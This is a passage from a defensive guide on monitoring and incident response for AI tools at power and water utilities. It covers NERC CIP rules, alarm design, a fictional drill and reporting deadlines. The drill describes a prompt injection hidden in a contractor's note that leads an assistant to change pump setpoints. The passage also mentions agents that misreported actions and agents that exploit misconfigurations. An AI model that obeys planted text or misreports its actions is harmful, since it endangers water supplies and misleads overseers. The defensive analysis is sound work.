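If operators ask 100 questions a day and each prompt carries 58 kilobytes of readings, a year of prompts takes up about two gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The bigger concern is how sensitive the contents are. A prompt log collects whatever staff paste into the assistant, including control logic and plant drawings, in one searchable place. An attacker would find the log more convenient than the originals, which are scattered across laptops and shared drives.

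FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the order that approved the power grid's first standard for internal monitoring, argues that an intruder in a security monitoring system can find information about how the company controls access to its network and use it to prepare an attack. FERC therefore rejected trade associations' claim that these systems are lower-risk because they don't control access.

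The utility can leave much of the sensitive material out of the log. The application can store a historian query and a hash of the data it returned, instead of the 1,440 pressure readings themselves. A hash is a short value computed from the data that would reveal any later change to it. For an uploaded drawing, the application can store the file's name and hash instead of the drawing itself. Text from outsiders is an exception and should be stored in full. If a contractor's note contained hidden instructions, an investigator would need the exact words the model read, and the contractor may have edited the note since.

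The engineer keeps full prompts for 90 days, flow records for a year, and approvals and commands for three years. The 90-day limit on prompts is a compromise. In the SesameOp case, the attackers had been inside the network for several months before Microsoft's team investigated, so 90 days of prompts would not have covered the beginning of the intrusion. The flow records would still have shown which machine contacted the AI provider and when.

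### Internal monitoring on the power grid

The fictional water utility can choose what to monitor, but the CIP standards will soon require larger power companies to use internal network security monitoring (INSM). INSM watches traffic inside a protected network for signs of an intruder who has already got past the firewall. FERC cites a NIST estimate that over 75% of network traffic now passes between servers, where defences at the network's edge don't inspect it.

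NERC's *CIP-015-1*, the first version of the standard, requires a company to choose network data feeds based on risk, use them to detect anomalous activity, and evaluate what it detects. The company must keep data on anomalous activity at least until it has finished responding to that activity, and protect its monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or change. It must keep evidence of compliance for three years, but may discard traffic that it considers normal. This is a weakness when monitoring AI tools, because a conversation with an approved AI service will usually look normal at the time.

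The standard does not specify which monitoring technology to use. NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) compares the options. A tap is a device on the cable that can copy every packet, but installing one usually requires an outage. Flow records can be forwarded without extra hardware and suit scattered sites, but they contain none of the traffic's content. The rationale uses "anomalous" for anything unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined. It also acknowledges that monitoring tools have limited ability to analyse encrypted traffic, produce many false alarms until they are tuned, and can fall behind when traffic is too heavy. The standard does not require the tools to block attacks.

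Version 1 covers only the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a company's most important control systems. FERC found this too narrow because an attacker who takes over a firewall or login server outside the perimeter can enter through a trusted connection. In NERC's report on grid security incidents in 2024, two of the three incidents were attempts to compromise such systems.

Version 2, CIP-015-2, therefore adds electronic access control or monitoring systems (EACMS), such as firewalls and authentication gateways, and physical access control systems (PACS), such as the servers behind door badges. It also covers shared infrastructure that hosts several virtual computers. Trade associations had opposed the extension, but 87% of the industry ballot supported the new version, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

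FERC approved version 2 of CIP-015 on August 10, 2026, but it doesn't take effect until October 1, 2029. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* explains that the effective date is the later of two dates. One is a year after version 1 takes effect (October 1, 2029), and the other is the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least a year after approval (October 1, 2027). Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the same schedule for companies under FERC's jurisdiction.

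| From | Monitoring must also cover |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 (version 1) | Traffic inside the perimeter at control centres, for high-impact systems and for medium-impact ones that outside computers can reach |
| October 1, 2029 (version 2 replaces version 1) | EACMS, PACS and shared infrastructure for those control centres |
| October 1, 2030 | The remaining reachable medium-impact systems, for example at substations and power stations, with other equipment in their perimeters |
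| October 1, 2031 | EACMS, PACS and shared infrastructure for those remaining systems |

A medium-impact system is "reachable" if an outside computer can get to it over a two-way network connection. The standard probably doesn't cover a substation that only sends data out through a data diode, which is reasonable because nobody can send a command in over that link.

### What CIP-015 would miss on the corporate side

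Suppose a planner at a power company uses an AI assistant on an office laptop. The assistant reads a corporate copy of the historian and calls a model in the cloud. The planner passes the assistant's advice to the control room, where an operator enters it. On another day, the planner lets an agent log in to the control systems through an intermediate system, the relay that the CIP standards require for remote access.

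The December 2025 draft of version 2 excludes traffic to or from non-CIP devices. Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready*, which covers the draft and FERC's August 2025 clarification, describes a similar limit, under which only communications among BES Cyber Systems, EACMS, PACS and other equipment in the perimeter are in scope. The table applies that limit to the planner's assistant and agent.

| Traffic | In scope of version 2? | What the monitoring would show |
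|---|---|---|
| Laptop to cloud model | No | Nothing |
| Laptop to the corporate copy of the historian | No | Nothing |
| Historian inside the perimeter to the corporate copy | Probably not | Perhaps the outgoing data, if a sensor happens to cover that link |
| Operator's screen to a controller | Yes | An ordinary command from the operator's screen |
| Laptop to the intermediate system | No | Nothing |
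| Intermediate system to the control systems | Yes | Commands from the agent's session |

Text injection and data theft would happen in the first two rows, so a company could comply fully and have no record of either. Monitoring starts where a command reaches the control systems, and by then the traffic looks the same whether the operator followed the AI's advice or their own idea. The last row is the best case because Version 2 should make the agent's commands visible, though they appear under the planner's name unless the agent has its own login.

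The gap is partly deliberate. In its comments on the proposal, OpenPolicy asked FERC to include office IT, and FERC ruled that this was outside the scope of a proceeding on OT. Another standard, CIP-005, requires companies to detect malicious traffic crossing the perimeter. This covers the historian's outgoing copy, but it does not cover the laptop either.

A company can monitor more than the standard requires, and Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring products, warns that a narrow approach to compliance limits the security benefit. A company that includes AI traffic should check that its filters don't remove it. NERC lists encrypted traffic among the low-value data that a well-focused system may exclude, and nearly all calls to AI services are encrypted. Excluding these calls from analysis would also remove data on their destination and volume.

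### Detection duties at low-impact sites

Most BES Cyber Systems have a low impact rating, and CIP-015 doesn't apply to them. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11*, issued on March 19, 2026, approved a requirement to detect malicious communications involving these systems. The current version of CIP-003 requires this only for vendors' remote access. The new version covers all traffic into or out of a low-impact system at a site, except time-sensitive signals between protection equipment. FERC expects 1,673 US companies to need changes and estimates that the paperwork for the detection requirement will take each one 20 hours and cost $1,940.

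Folkerth (2026), in *CIP low impact from the ground up*, gives the effective date as July 1, 2029, and warns that three years may be tight for medium and large companies. Folkerth works for ReliabilityFirst, another of NERC's regional bodies. The new standard doesn't define the "user" whom companies must authenticate, but Folkerth writes that it could be a person, a group, an automated system or agentic AI. That reading is sensible, and it would mean that even a small wind farm's records include an agent's login.

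The duty would apply to a server at that wind farm if the server were part of a low-impact system and sent turbine data straight to a cloud model, but not to a head-office assistant that works from a copy of that data. Even at the wind farm, the standard requires only detection of "known or suspected malicious communications". Data sent to an approved AI provider using an attacker's key would probably not raise suspicion.

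NERC's *CIP-003-11* lists acceptable evidence, including intrusion detection, alerts about changes to normal communications, and manual log reviews, but it sets no interval for the reviews. A company may therefore satisfy an auditor by reading its firewall log once a month, even though an intruder using AI can cross a network in minutes.

One commenter, Tammer Haddad, told FERC that a "detection-only approach" would let attackers stay in the network after being detected. FERC declined to add a requirement to respond, because companies with low-impact systems must already have incident response plans. Folkerth reads the standard as implying that a detection should activate the plan, but it would have been safer for the standard to say so explicitly.

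### Three useful alarms

An alarm for a new AI destination compares outgoing connections with the addresses in the AI inventory. In the office, it can find unapproved chatbots and newly active features, but somebody has to keep the list of AI providers current. The rule can be simpler in the plant, where control systems contact so few outside addresses that any new one should be checked, whether or not it belongs to an AI company. Folkerth's advice on firewall rules helps here. The reason given for a connection should explain why it is necessary. "To communicate with the historian" does that, but "Port 20000 is DNP3" only names an industrial protocol. The alarm misses AI traffic that uses an address already on the list, such as the alarm summaries that used the vendor's licence server.

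A write from an account that should only read is one of the best signs of trouble. An alarm for these writes should cover refused attempts as well as successful ones, since a refused command may be the only warning before the attacker finds an account that can write. Some systems don't log refusals by default. A network sensor must decode the industrial protocol well enough to distinguish a write from a read. Many of these protocols carry no account name, so the sensor has to identify the sender by its machine's address. The alarm also misses an AI tool that uses an engineer's account, because that account is allowed to write.

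An alarm for commands without a matching approval covers that case better, because it checks for a person's recorded decision regardless of which account sent the command. Operators also change setpoints on their own initiative, so the fictional utility asks them to enter a short reason for each change. An attacker who could write to the approval records could add the missing approval. Malware might also send commands straight to a PLC, leaving no entry in the SCADA log. The utility therefore compares the approvals with commands copied by a network sensor and with the setpoints in the PLCs.

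This alarm can't catch a harmful proposal that an operator approves, because the approval will match the command perfectly.

All three alarms need logs to keep arriving, so the engineer added a check for any source that sends nothing for ten minutes. Planned work regularly triggers this check. NERC's drafters regard suppressing alerts during maintenance as a sign of a mature monitoring system, and without suppression a turbine overhaul could produce more false alarms than staff can handle. But vendors and their tools also log in more often during maintenance, so the check for approvals should stay on. The maintenance plan can serve as the approval for the expected commands.

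### One attack among 1.5 million calls

CISA advises owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. The same comparison is essential for security alarms. In an invented example, a large company's AI tools make 50,000 calls a day to models and other software, and the company suffers one attack in 30 days. A general anomaly detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the calls and has a 90% chance of flagging the attack.

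The detector raises 50 false alarms a day, or 1,500 in 30 days. If each attack produces at most one alarm, the expected number of real alarms in the same period is 0.9, so about one alarm in 1,670 (0.06%) would be real. Checking the false alarms at ten minutes each would take 8 hours and 20 minutes a day.

The detector examines 1.5 million calls for every attack, so even at 99.9% accuracy on harmless calls it would raise about 1,500 false alarms per attack. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 1.7 million.

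Trade associations told FERC that extending INSM beyond the perimeter would require more tools, produce more false positives and cause alert fatigue. FERC replied that companies could set alert thresholds and baselines that reduce false alarms. They can, but a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If it cut false alarms to 150 a month and the chance of detecting an attack to 60%, about 0.4% of alarms would be real.

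Checking commands against approvals narrows the search with less work, because most AI calls only read data or produce text. Suppose 200 of the 50,000 daily calls send a command to the plant, or 6,000 in 30 days. If 1% of the legitimate commands lack a matching approval because of a wrong clock or a forgotten number, the company gets 60 false alarms a month instead of 1,500.

| Alarm rule | False alarms in 30 days | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alarms that are real |
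|---|---|---|---|
| Any unusual call | 1,500 | 90% | 0.06% |
| Any unusual call, stricter threshold | 150 | 60% | 0.4% |
| Command without a matching approval | 60 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Unusual command without a matching approval | 0.06 | 81% | 93% |

The third rule still produces far more false alarms than real ones, but two alarms a day is manageable. Somebody can also check each one quickly by phoning the control room and asking who changed the setpoint, whereas there is no such quick check for an alarm about an unusual prompt.

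A company shouldn't rely on the rule in the last row alone, because that row is based on the assumption that unusual commands and missing approvals are independent. In practice they tend to occur together. In a storm, operators make unusual changes in a hurry and forget to record them, and NERC notes that weather events can set off large numbers of alerts. A company could use the combination to decide which unmatched commands to check first.

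Both approval-based rules apply only to attacks that end in an unapproved command. Somebody stealing drawings through an AI account would trigger neither, so the company still needs limits on outgoing data for each machine and account. The general detector's output is useful mainly to an investigator who already has a reason to look, and it shouldn't trigger overnight alerts to on-call staff.

### Whether monitoring should come first

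Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, argues that companies should install monitoring in OT before AI makes OT more complex. Lee writes that too many companies already can't determine what happened, when or why after an incident. An AI tool that acts in the plant adds another possible cause, and without records an investigator could not distinguish the tool's mistake from an attack or a broken sensor.

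Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the environments it assessed. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells such monitoring. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because a company that can afford full monitoring probably has more security staff and better backups. The argument about finding causes doesn't depend on these numbers.

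Delaying an AI assistant until every substation has a sensor also carries risk, because staff who have no approved assistant may use a chatbot on their own phones, where the company has no logs. The wait could be long, since power companies have until October 2031 to finish what CIP-015 requires. If the assistant reads a one-way copy and can't send anything to the plant, waiting would gain very little, because logs from the application and the proxy are enough to start with.

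Lee's order is right for tools with write access. Before approving such a tool, the owner should be able to trace a command from the pump back to the person who issued it, and can test this on ordinary commands. The fictional utility's engineer picked ten setpoint changes at random from the previous month and tried to trace each one. Seven took a few minutes each. Two others led to the evening operator's login, which was still open on the SCADA screen and which the night shift had been using. The last trace failed because a PLC's clock was an hour off.

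The operators now switch logins at every shift change without closing the alarm display. The engineer corrected the clock and found three more with the same fault. The operations manager agreed not to consider write access for any AI tool until the engineer could trace a new sample of ten without a gap.

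## Reporting an incident and running the plant without AI

The fictional utility can trace most setpoint changes to a person, but its staff have never practised responding to a change traced to the pump assistant. The assistant still can't send commands, so the engineer wrote a drill about a possible later version. In the drill, the assistant reads contractors' maintenance notes and changes setpoints itself. Its limits are four stations an hour, 0.2 bar per change and 0.4 bar per station per day.

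The drill starts at 09:00 on Tuesday, December 8, 2026. In the scenario, a water main near station 17 burst at 08:40, and 3,000 homes have little or no water. An operator looking for the cause finds 24 setpoint changes since 03:00 that nobody on shift made. The changes raised the pressure at 12 stations by 0.4 bar each.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Operators close the valves around the burst and take over the setpoints at the 12 stations |
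| 09:05 | The engineer disables the assistant's SCADA account and checks that the system rejects a harmless test command from it |
| 09:10 | The engineer blocks the assistant's network connections |
| 09:20 | The engineer copies the logs and the notes, and asks the AI provider and the assistant's vendor to keep their own records |
| 10:30 | The engineer finds an instruction hidden in a note, which somebody edited at 23:40 on Monday through a contractor's account |
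| 12:00 | All 12 stations are back at their standard pressure |
| 14:00 | On an isolated computer, the model follows the hidden instruction in 4 of 10 runs |
| Wednesday | The engineer compares the PLC programs with their backups |
| Following week | The assistant returns with read-only access |

### From a safe state to a cut connection

Shutting down a pumping station is rarely safe, because it would spread the outage, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater into cracked pipes. The operators therefore return each station to its standard pressure. They do this in small steps, since a sudden change can send a shock wave through the pipes and break another one. They look up the standard pressure in the utility's printed schedule for each station. CISA and its partners advise owners to keep a record of a "known good state" for this purpose.

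Next, the engineer disables the assistant's account in the SCADA system to remove its write access. This comes before blocking the internet connections. If the engineer only cut the connection to the model, the application could still send queued commands, and a thief with the assistant's login could still use it. The engineer then blocks the connections to prevent further data theft and keep new instructions from arriving. The engineer leaves the assistant's computer running because switching it off would erase the contents of its memory.

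The sequence took ten minutes in the drill because the engineer was at work. At 03:00 the operators would have had no engineer there, so the utility gave them a one-page instruction and the permissions to disable the account.

Staff who don't know what an AI tool can reach may shut down far more than necessary. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that ordinary incident response doesn't adequately cover AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe, and that failing to grasp an incident's scope could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". The fictional utility's inventory lists every system the assistant can reach, so the operators can leave the SCADA system running.

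The engineer has to save the evidence before anyone deletes the hostile note or restarts the assistant, since either could destroy the best evidence. The records to save are the note with its edit history, the full prompts and replies, the model version, the assistant's stored memory, its list of functions and the SCADA log. Asking the assistant why it changed the setpoints can't replace these records, because agents in earlier tests reported actions they had never taken.

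### Attack, model error or vendor change

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned data. A plant should also consider changes by the vendor, which are deliberate but not hostile.

| Cause | Signs | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
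| Attack | Instructions in a document, an unfamiliar login, a command that bypassed the assistant's application | Credentials, the document's source, whatever let the attacker in |
| Model error | Clean inputs; the same model sometimes makes the same mistake in tests | Limits, prompt, or the decision to use AI for the task |
| Vendor change | The trouble began after an update; the old version does better on the same inputs | Model version, contract, approval procedure |

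The engineer tests these explanations by running the saved prompt again on a computer with no connection to the plant, with and without the suspicious text. Each version needs repeated runs because the model may follow a hidden instruction only some of the time. If it does so 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance that five runs with the text will all look harmless, and about a 3% chance that ten will.

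Two causes can also combine. A hostile note in the maintenance software may have no effect for weeks, until the provider releases a model that is more likely to follow it. The engineer therefore also runs the test on the previous model version, if the provider still offers it.

There is little official guidance on this work. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

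Before returning the assistant to service, the engineer removes the note, clears the assistant's memory, replaces its credentials and repeats the saved tests. The assistant then has read access only, and restoring its write access would require a full review.

### Evidence on the provider's servers

Some records exist only at the AI provider. If a model browses the web or runs code on the provider's servers, the plant's logs don't record it. The provider also has a record of which IP addresses were used to log in to the utility's account. In the SesameOp intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the attackers' account and established that they had never used its models.

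These records may be gone by the time an investigator asks for them. Providers commonly delete the prompts and replies of business customers after days or weeks, while an intruder can go unnoticed for months. If the AI is a feature inside another product, that product's vendor is the provider's customer, so the provider may refuse to deal with the utility. Staff who used personal accounts can delete their own history. A provider may also have retired the model version that made the mistake, which makes the replay test impossible.

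Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. This appeals to plants because a provider can't leak drawings it hasn't kept. But it also leaves the customer's own logs as the only evidence after an incident.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum that US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued on December 3, 2026. The memorandum tells prosecutors evaluating a company's compliance programme to consider whether its records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did. It gives zero data retention as an example of a choice they should examine, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use. Prosecutors should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's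 actions across several companies' systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

The memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular way of keeping records. It concerns criminal investigations of businesses, and few plant incidents will lead to one. Still, its questions are a good test for any plant. The fictional utility could justify zero retention for the pump assistant because the utility's own application logs every prompt and the model runs nothing on the provider's servers. Zero retention would be harder to justify for an office assistant that browses the web.

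CISA and its partners recommend that cloud contracts spell out responsibilities for incident response and audits. For an AI tool, the contract should secure:

- a stated retention period for prompts, replies and records of any functions the provider ran
- a contact who answers at any hour, and a deadline of a few hours for freezing records on request
- copies in a searchable form, with the time and model version of each reply
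- prompt notice of security incidents at the provider
- continued access to a retired model version for tests
- the same terms for any subcontractor that hosts the model

A small utility won't get all of these from a large provider. Logging prompts itself is the best substitute, and it needs nobody's consent.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

Five sets of rules could apply to an AI incident at a power or water company in the United States or the European Union. They differ in who must report and how quickly.

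| Rule | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008-6 | Power companies with high- or medium-impact systems, on determining that somebody compromised or disrupted a protected system, or tried to | One hour; for an attempt, the end of the next calendar day | The grid's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and, in the US, CISA |
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Covered critical infrastructure companies, on reasonably believing that a qualifying cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |
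| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, on becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | National incident response team or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of digital products, on becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or for an incident a month after the notification | National incident response team and the EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) |
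| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, on finding a likely link between the system and a serious incident | Immediately, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority |

CIP-008-6, which is now binding, also requires a power company to send updates within seven days of learning new details about the attack's effect, its route or how far the intruder got. The company must test its response plan at least every 15 months. A drill like the fictional utility's would count if it covered a reportable incident.

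The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) still has no final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. In July 2026, it expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10. The draft under review is not public, so nobody outside government can say exactly which companies and incidents it covers. The 2024 proposal would have included water systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

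Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA for now, although CIP-008-6 also requires power companies to do so. Others can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure. Since November 9, CISA's online form has used the terms of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to describe attackers' behaviour. The fictional utility's engineer has already described its attack paths in those terms and can copy most of them into the form.

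The EU rules divide incident reporting duties between the plant and its suppliers. NIS2 is a directive, so the utility follows the national law that implements it. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which started on September 11, 2026, applies to the product's maker. Article 73 of the AI Act also applies mainly to the maker, but a utility that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately tell the maker and then the authorities. The maker must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. Because of the AI Act's postponement, Article 73 will have little effect on water and power plants before December 2027.

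### When there was no attacker

Of the five reporting duties, only the AI Act's mentions AI. The other four cover incidents involving an AI tool based on their effects, such as a disrupted control system or a loss of service. This difference matters little for an attack like the one in the drill. But if the model makes a mistake by itself, whether the plant must report it depends heavily on whether the plant is in Europe or North America.

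NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an incident doesn't need an attacker. The early warning has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, which would be pointless if only malicious acts counted. An EU utility would therefore have to report an outage in which a faulty model cut off 3,000 homes, if the disruption was severe enough to count as "significant". Article 73 of the AI Act covers the "malfunctioning" of an AI system as well as incidents, so it would also apply if the system were high-risk and the harm serious.

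The US rules focus on attacks. NERC's definition of a cyber security incident covers "a malicious act or suspicious event". Unexplained setpoint changes are suspicious, so a power company may have to report them before it knows the cause. If it then finds that the cause was an ordinary model error, the definition no longer fits well. CIRCIA concerns events that harm a system or its information "without lawful authority". An assistant that used its approved access to choose a bad setpoint had that authority. An agent that found a way around its limits would be harder to classify, and it is unclear whether the final rule will settle the question.

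The Cyber Resilience Act falls in between. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, but an incident can count as severe without one if it affects the product's ability to protect important data or functions. Bad advice about pump pressure would rarely meet that test. It is also unclear whether a model's general tendency to follow hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability in a particular product, and a manufacturer that treats it as one will have many more reports to file.

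An AI error at an American water utility could thus cut off service to thousands of homes without the utility having to file a federal cyber report. The utility may still have to report the loss of pressure to its state's drinking-water regulator, but that report might not mention AI. Regulators would then learn little about AI errors in American plants, even if such errors became common.

### What would be due after the drill

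The table applies these rules to the drill. We assume that the EU version of the utility has 60 employees, above NIS2's usual threshold of 50, and that its national authority would consider the outage significant. The power company is imaginary, and its assistant disrupted a medium-impact control centre in the same way.

| Organisation | Report | Due |
|---|---|---|
| US water utility, today | Voluntary report to CISA | No deadline |
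| US water utility, if CIRCIA's rule applied | Report to CISA | Friday, 10:30 |
| US power company | Notice to E-ISAC and CISA | Tuesday, 11:30 |
| EU water utility | NIS2 early warning | Wednesday, 09:00 |
| EU water utility | NIS2 notification | Friday, 09:00 |
| EU water utility | NIS2 final report, if it sent the notification on Friday | January 11, 2027 |
| Maker of the assistant, selling in the EU | Early warning and notification under the Cyber Resilience Act | Wednesday and Friday, 10:45 |
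| Same maker, if the AI Act's high-risk duties applied | Article 73 report | December 23 at the latest |

The deadlines run from different moments. The EU utility's 24 hours start at 09:00, when it knew it had a serious disruption. The American deadlines start at 10:30, when the hidden instruction gave the engineer good reason to believe this was an attack. The maker's deadlines start at 10:45, when the engineer phoned with the evidence. A company should write down these moments as they happen, because it may later have to show when it knew.

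The power company has by far the least time to report. Its one-hour deadline would fall at 11:30, before the pressure was back to normal and before anyone had tested the model. The first notice can be short, though, because CIP-008-6 requires only what the company knows by then.

The 15-day deadline for the Article 73 report applies if the burst main seriously harmed property. The two-day deadline probably wouldn't apply, because the disruption would have to be irreversible and a crew can repair a water main.

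### One incident, several reports

Companies complain that they must report the same incident to several authorities, each with its own deadline and definition. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard this again from a panel of six industry representatives in July 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, the energy participants named eight federal regulations they considered duplicative or conflicting. These included the CIP standards, the Department of Energy's Form OE-417 (which power companies use to report disturbances), and the security directives for pipelines. A publicly traded company may also have to disclose the incident to investors within four business days.

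The panel provides little evidence of how large the burden is. Only two of its members represented the energy sector, both from associations of private companies, and GAO attributes most of the energy findings to one or two people. In a separate review, GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of the 19 it assigned to energy, only CIP-008-6 and Form OE-417 require incident reports. Power companies filed 16 reports in the first four years of CIP-008-6, none about an incident that had compromised or disrupted a protected system.

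Still, the overlap is worst in the first hours, when a small company's only security engineer may have to choose between saving logs and filling in forms. One participant also mentioned a conflict between protecting sensitive information and reporting it. Ampyx Cyber thinks the participant was probably referring to CIP-011, because the details that make a report useful may be the ones a power company has to protect. An AI incident would make this conflict harder to manage, since the most useful evidence is often a full prompt, which can contain network diagrams.

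The government has replied that the final CIRCIA rule will reduce the overlap. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The law itself lets CISA accept a substantially similar report that a company has already sent to another agency, if the two agencies have a sharing agreement. But in October, the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed harmonisation first among the issues companies may want to raise with the White House.

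The European Commission proposed a similar solution in November 2025, a single online entry point for reports under NIS2, the EU's data protection law and several other laws. The AI Act also narrows the reporting duty in its Article 73 for some makers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws.

Shared forms would help, and power companies can already submit their CIP-008-6 reports on Form OE-417. But shared forms wouldn't settle the disagreement over what counts as an incident, which matters more for AI. Until regulators settle it, a company can prepare one fact sheet with the time of discovery, the systems affected, the effect on service, the suspected cause and the steps taken, since most of the reports include some version of these facts.

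### The ten practices of October 2026

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have published separate guidance on agents that misbehave without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose title uses the government's new term for AI, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies write that the practices "may also apply to deployers".

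| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
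| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

The guidance centres on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agencies give the example of an agent manipulating physical equipment without authorisation. A footnote excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because the attacker's text counts as an instruction. The drill would therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the assistant had raised the pressure beyond its permitted range without a hostile note prompting it, that would probably have been a control incident. The voluntary guidance covers some errors that the binding US rules leave out.

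Several of the recommendations suit a plant. The agencies advise owners to write down in advance how they will respond to particular scenarios, automate the response where they can, and build a way to stop an agent quickly. They also tell owners to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An AI system should test the controls only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, which rules out running such a test on a working pumping station.

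The agencies also want organisations to define near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. This may be the most useful idea for a small utility, because near-misses cause no damage and happen more often than accidents. One example is a command that the SCADA system rejected because the assistant had no permission to send it. The fictional utility's engineer now reviews these rejected commands every month.

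Other parts require far more staff than a water utility has. An organisation with one security engineer can hold a drill twice a year, but it is unlikely to develop a severity score or hire outside evaluators. It could reasonably ask its AI vendor to follow the ten practices and report any control incidents that affect the product.

### Failing back to ordinary control

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask for failsafes that let an AI system "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". They want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. The response plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and cover both attacks on it and failures that no attacker caused. Owners should also set performance thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI.

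Stopping the AI can be harmful if nobody has decided what happens next. Suppose the assistant lowers the water pressure at 02:00 to save electricity and then loses its connection. The PLC would keep the low setpoint at 07:00, when many people are showering. In the drill, the PLC stores the standard schedule and returns to it if an AI-chosen setpoint is more than two hours old. Setpoints that an operator entered don't expire.

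The utility already tracks how often operators reject the assistant's proposals. If they reject more than three in ten over a week, they stop using the assistant until the engineer has found out why.

Working without the assistant is much easier than working without the SCADA system, so a plan should treat the two cases separately. Without the assistant, the fictional utility uses some extra electricity. If it also loses the SCADA system, for instance because an intruder got into the server, it has to send people to the pumping stations. Only 15% of the practitioners in the SANS survey said they could safely run by hand for more than 48 hours.

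A rough calculation shows why so few are confident. If each station takes 35 minutes, including the drive, visiting all 40 takes 23 hours and 20 minutes of work, which three people could just complete in an eight-hour shift. With a fourth person coordinating, the utility would have four posts to fill around the clock, which normally takes 20 people. Its 12 operators would each have to work 56 hours a week, even if nobody were ill or on leave, and they would still have the treatment plants to run. The PLCs would keep the pumps going between visits, so the town would probably have water for a while, but a second burst main could easily overwhelm the team.

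CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can make this worse by eroding the skills needed for manual operation. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour and leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They argue for building in resilience now, before it becomes too expensive. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reached a similar view in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and wants resilience to be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

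Both arguments concern national policy, but a plant can test at little expense how well it runs without AI. The fictional utility now runs one night a month without the assistant, and twice a year it operates five stations by hand for a full shift. On the first night, two newer operators had to phone a colleague because they had never chosen a night pressure themselves. The printed schedule was also wrong for two stations that the utility had rebuilt since the last check.
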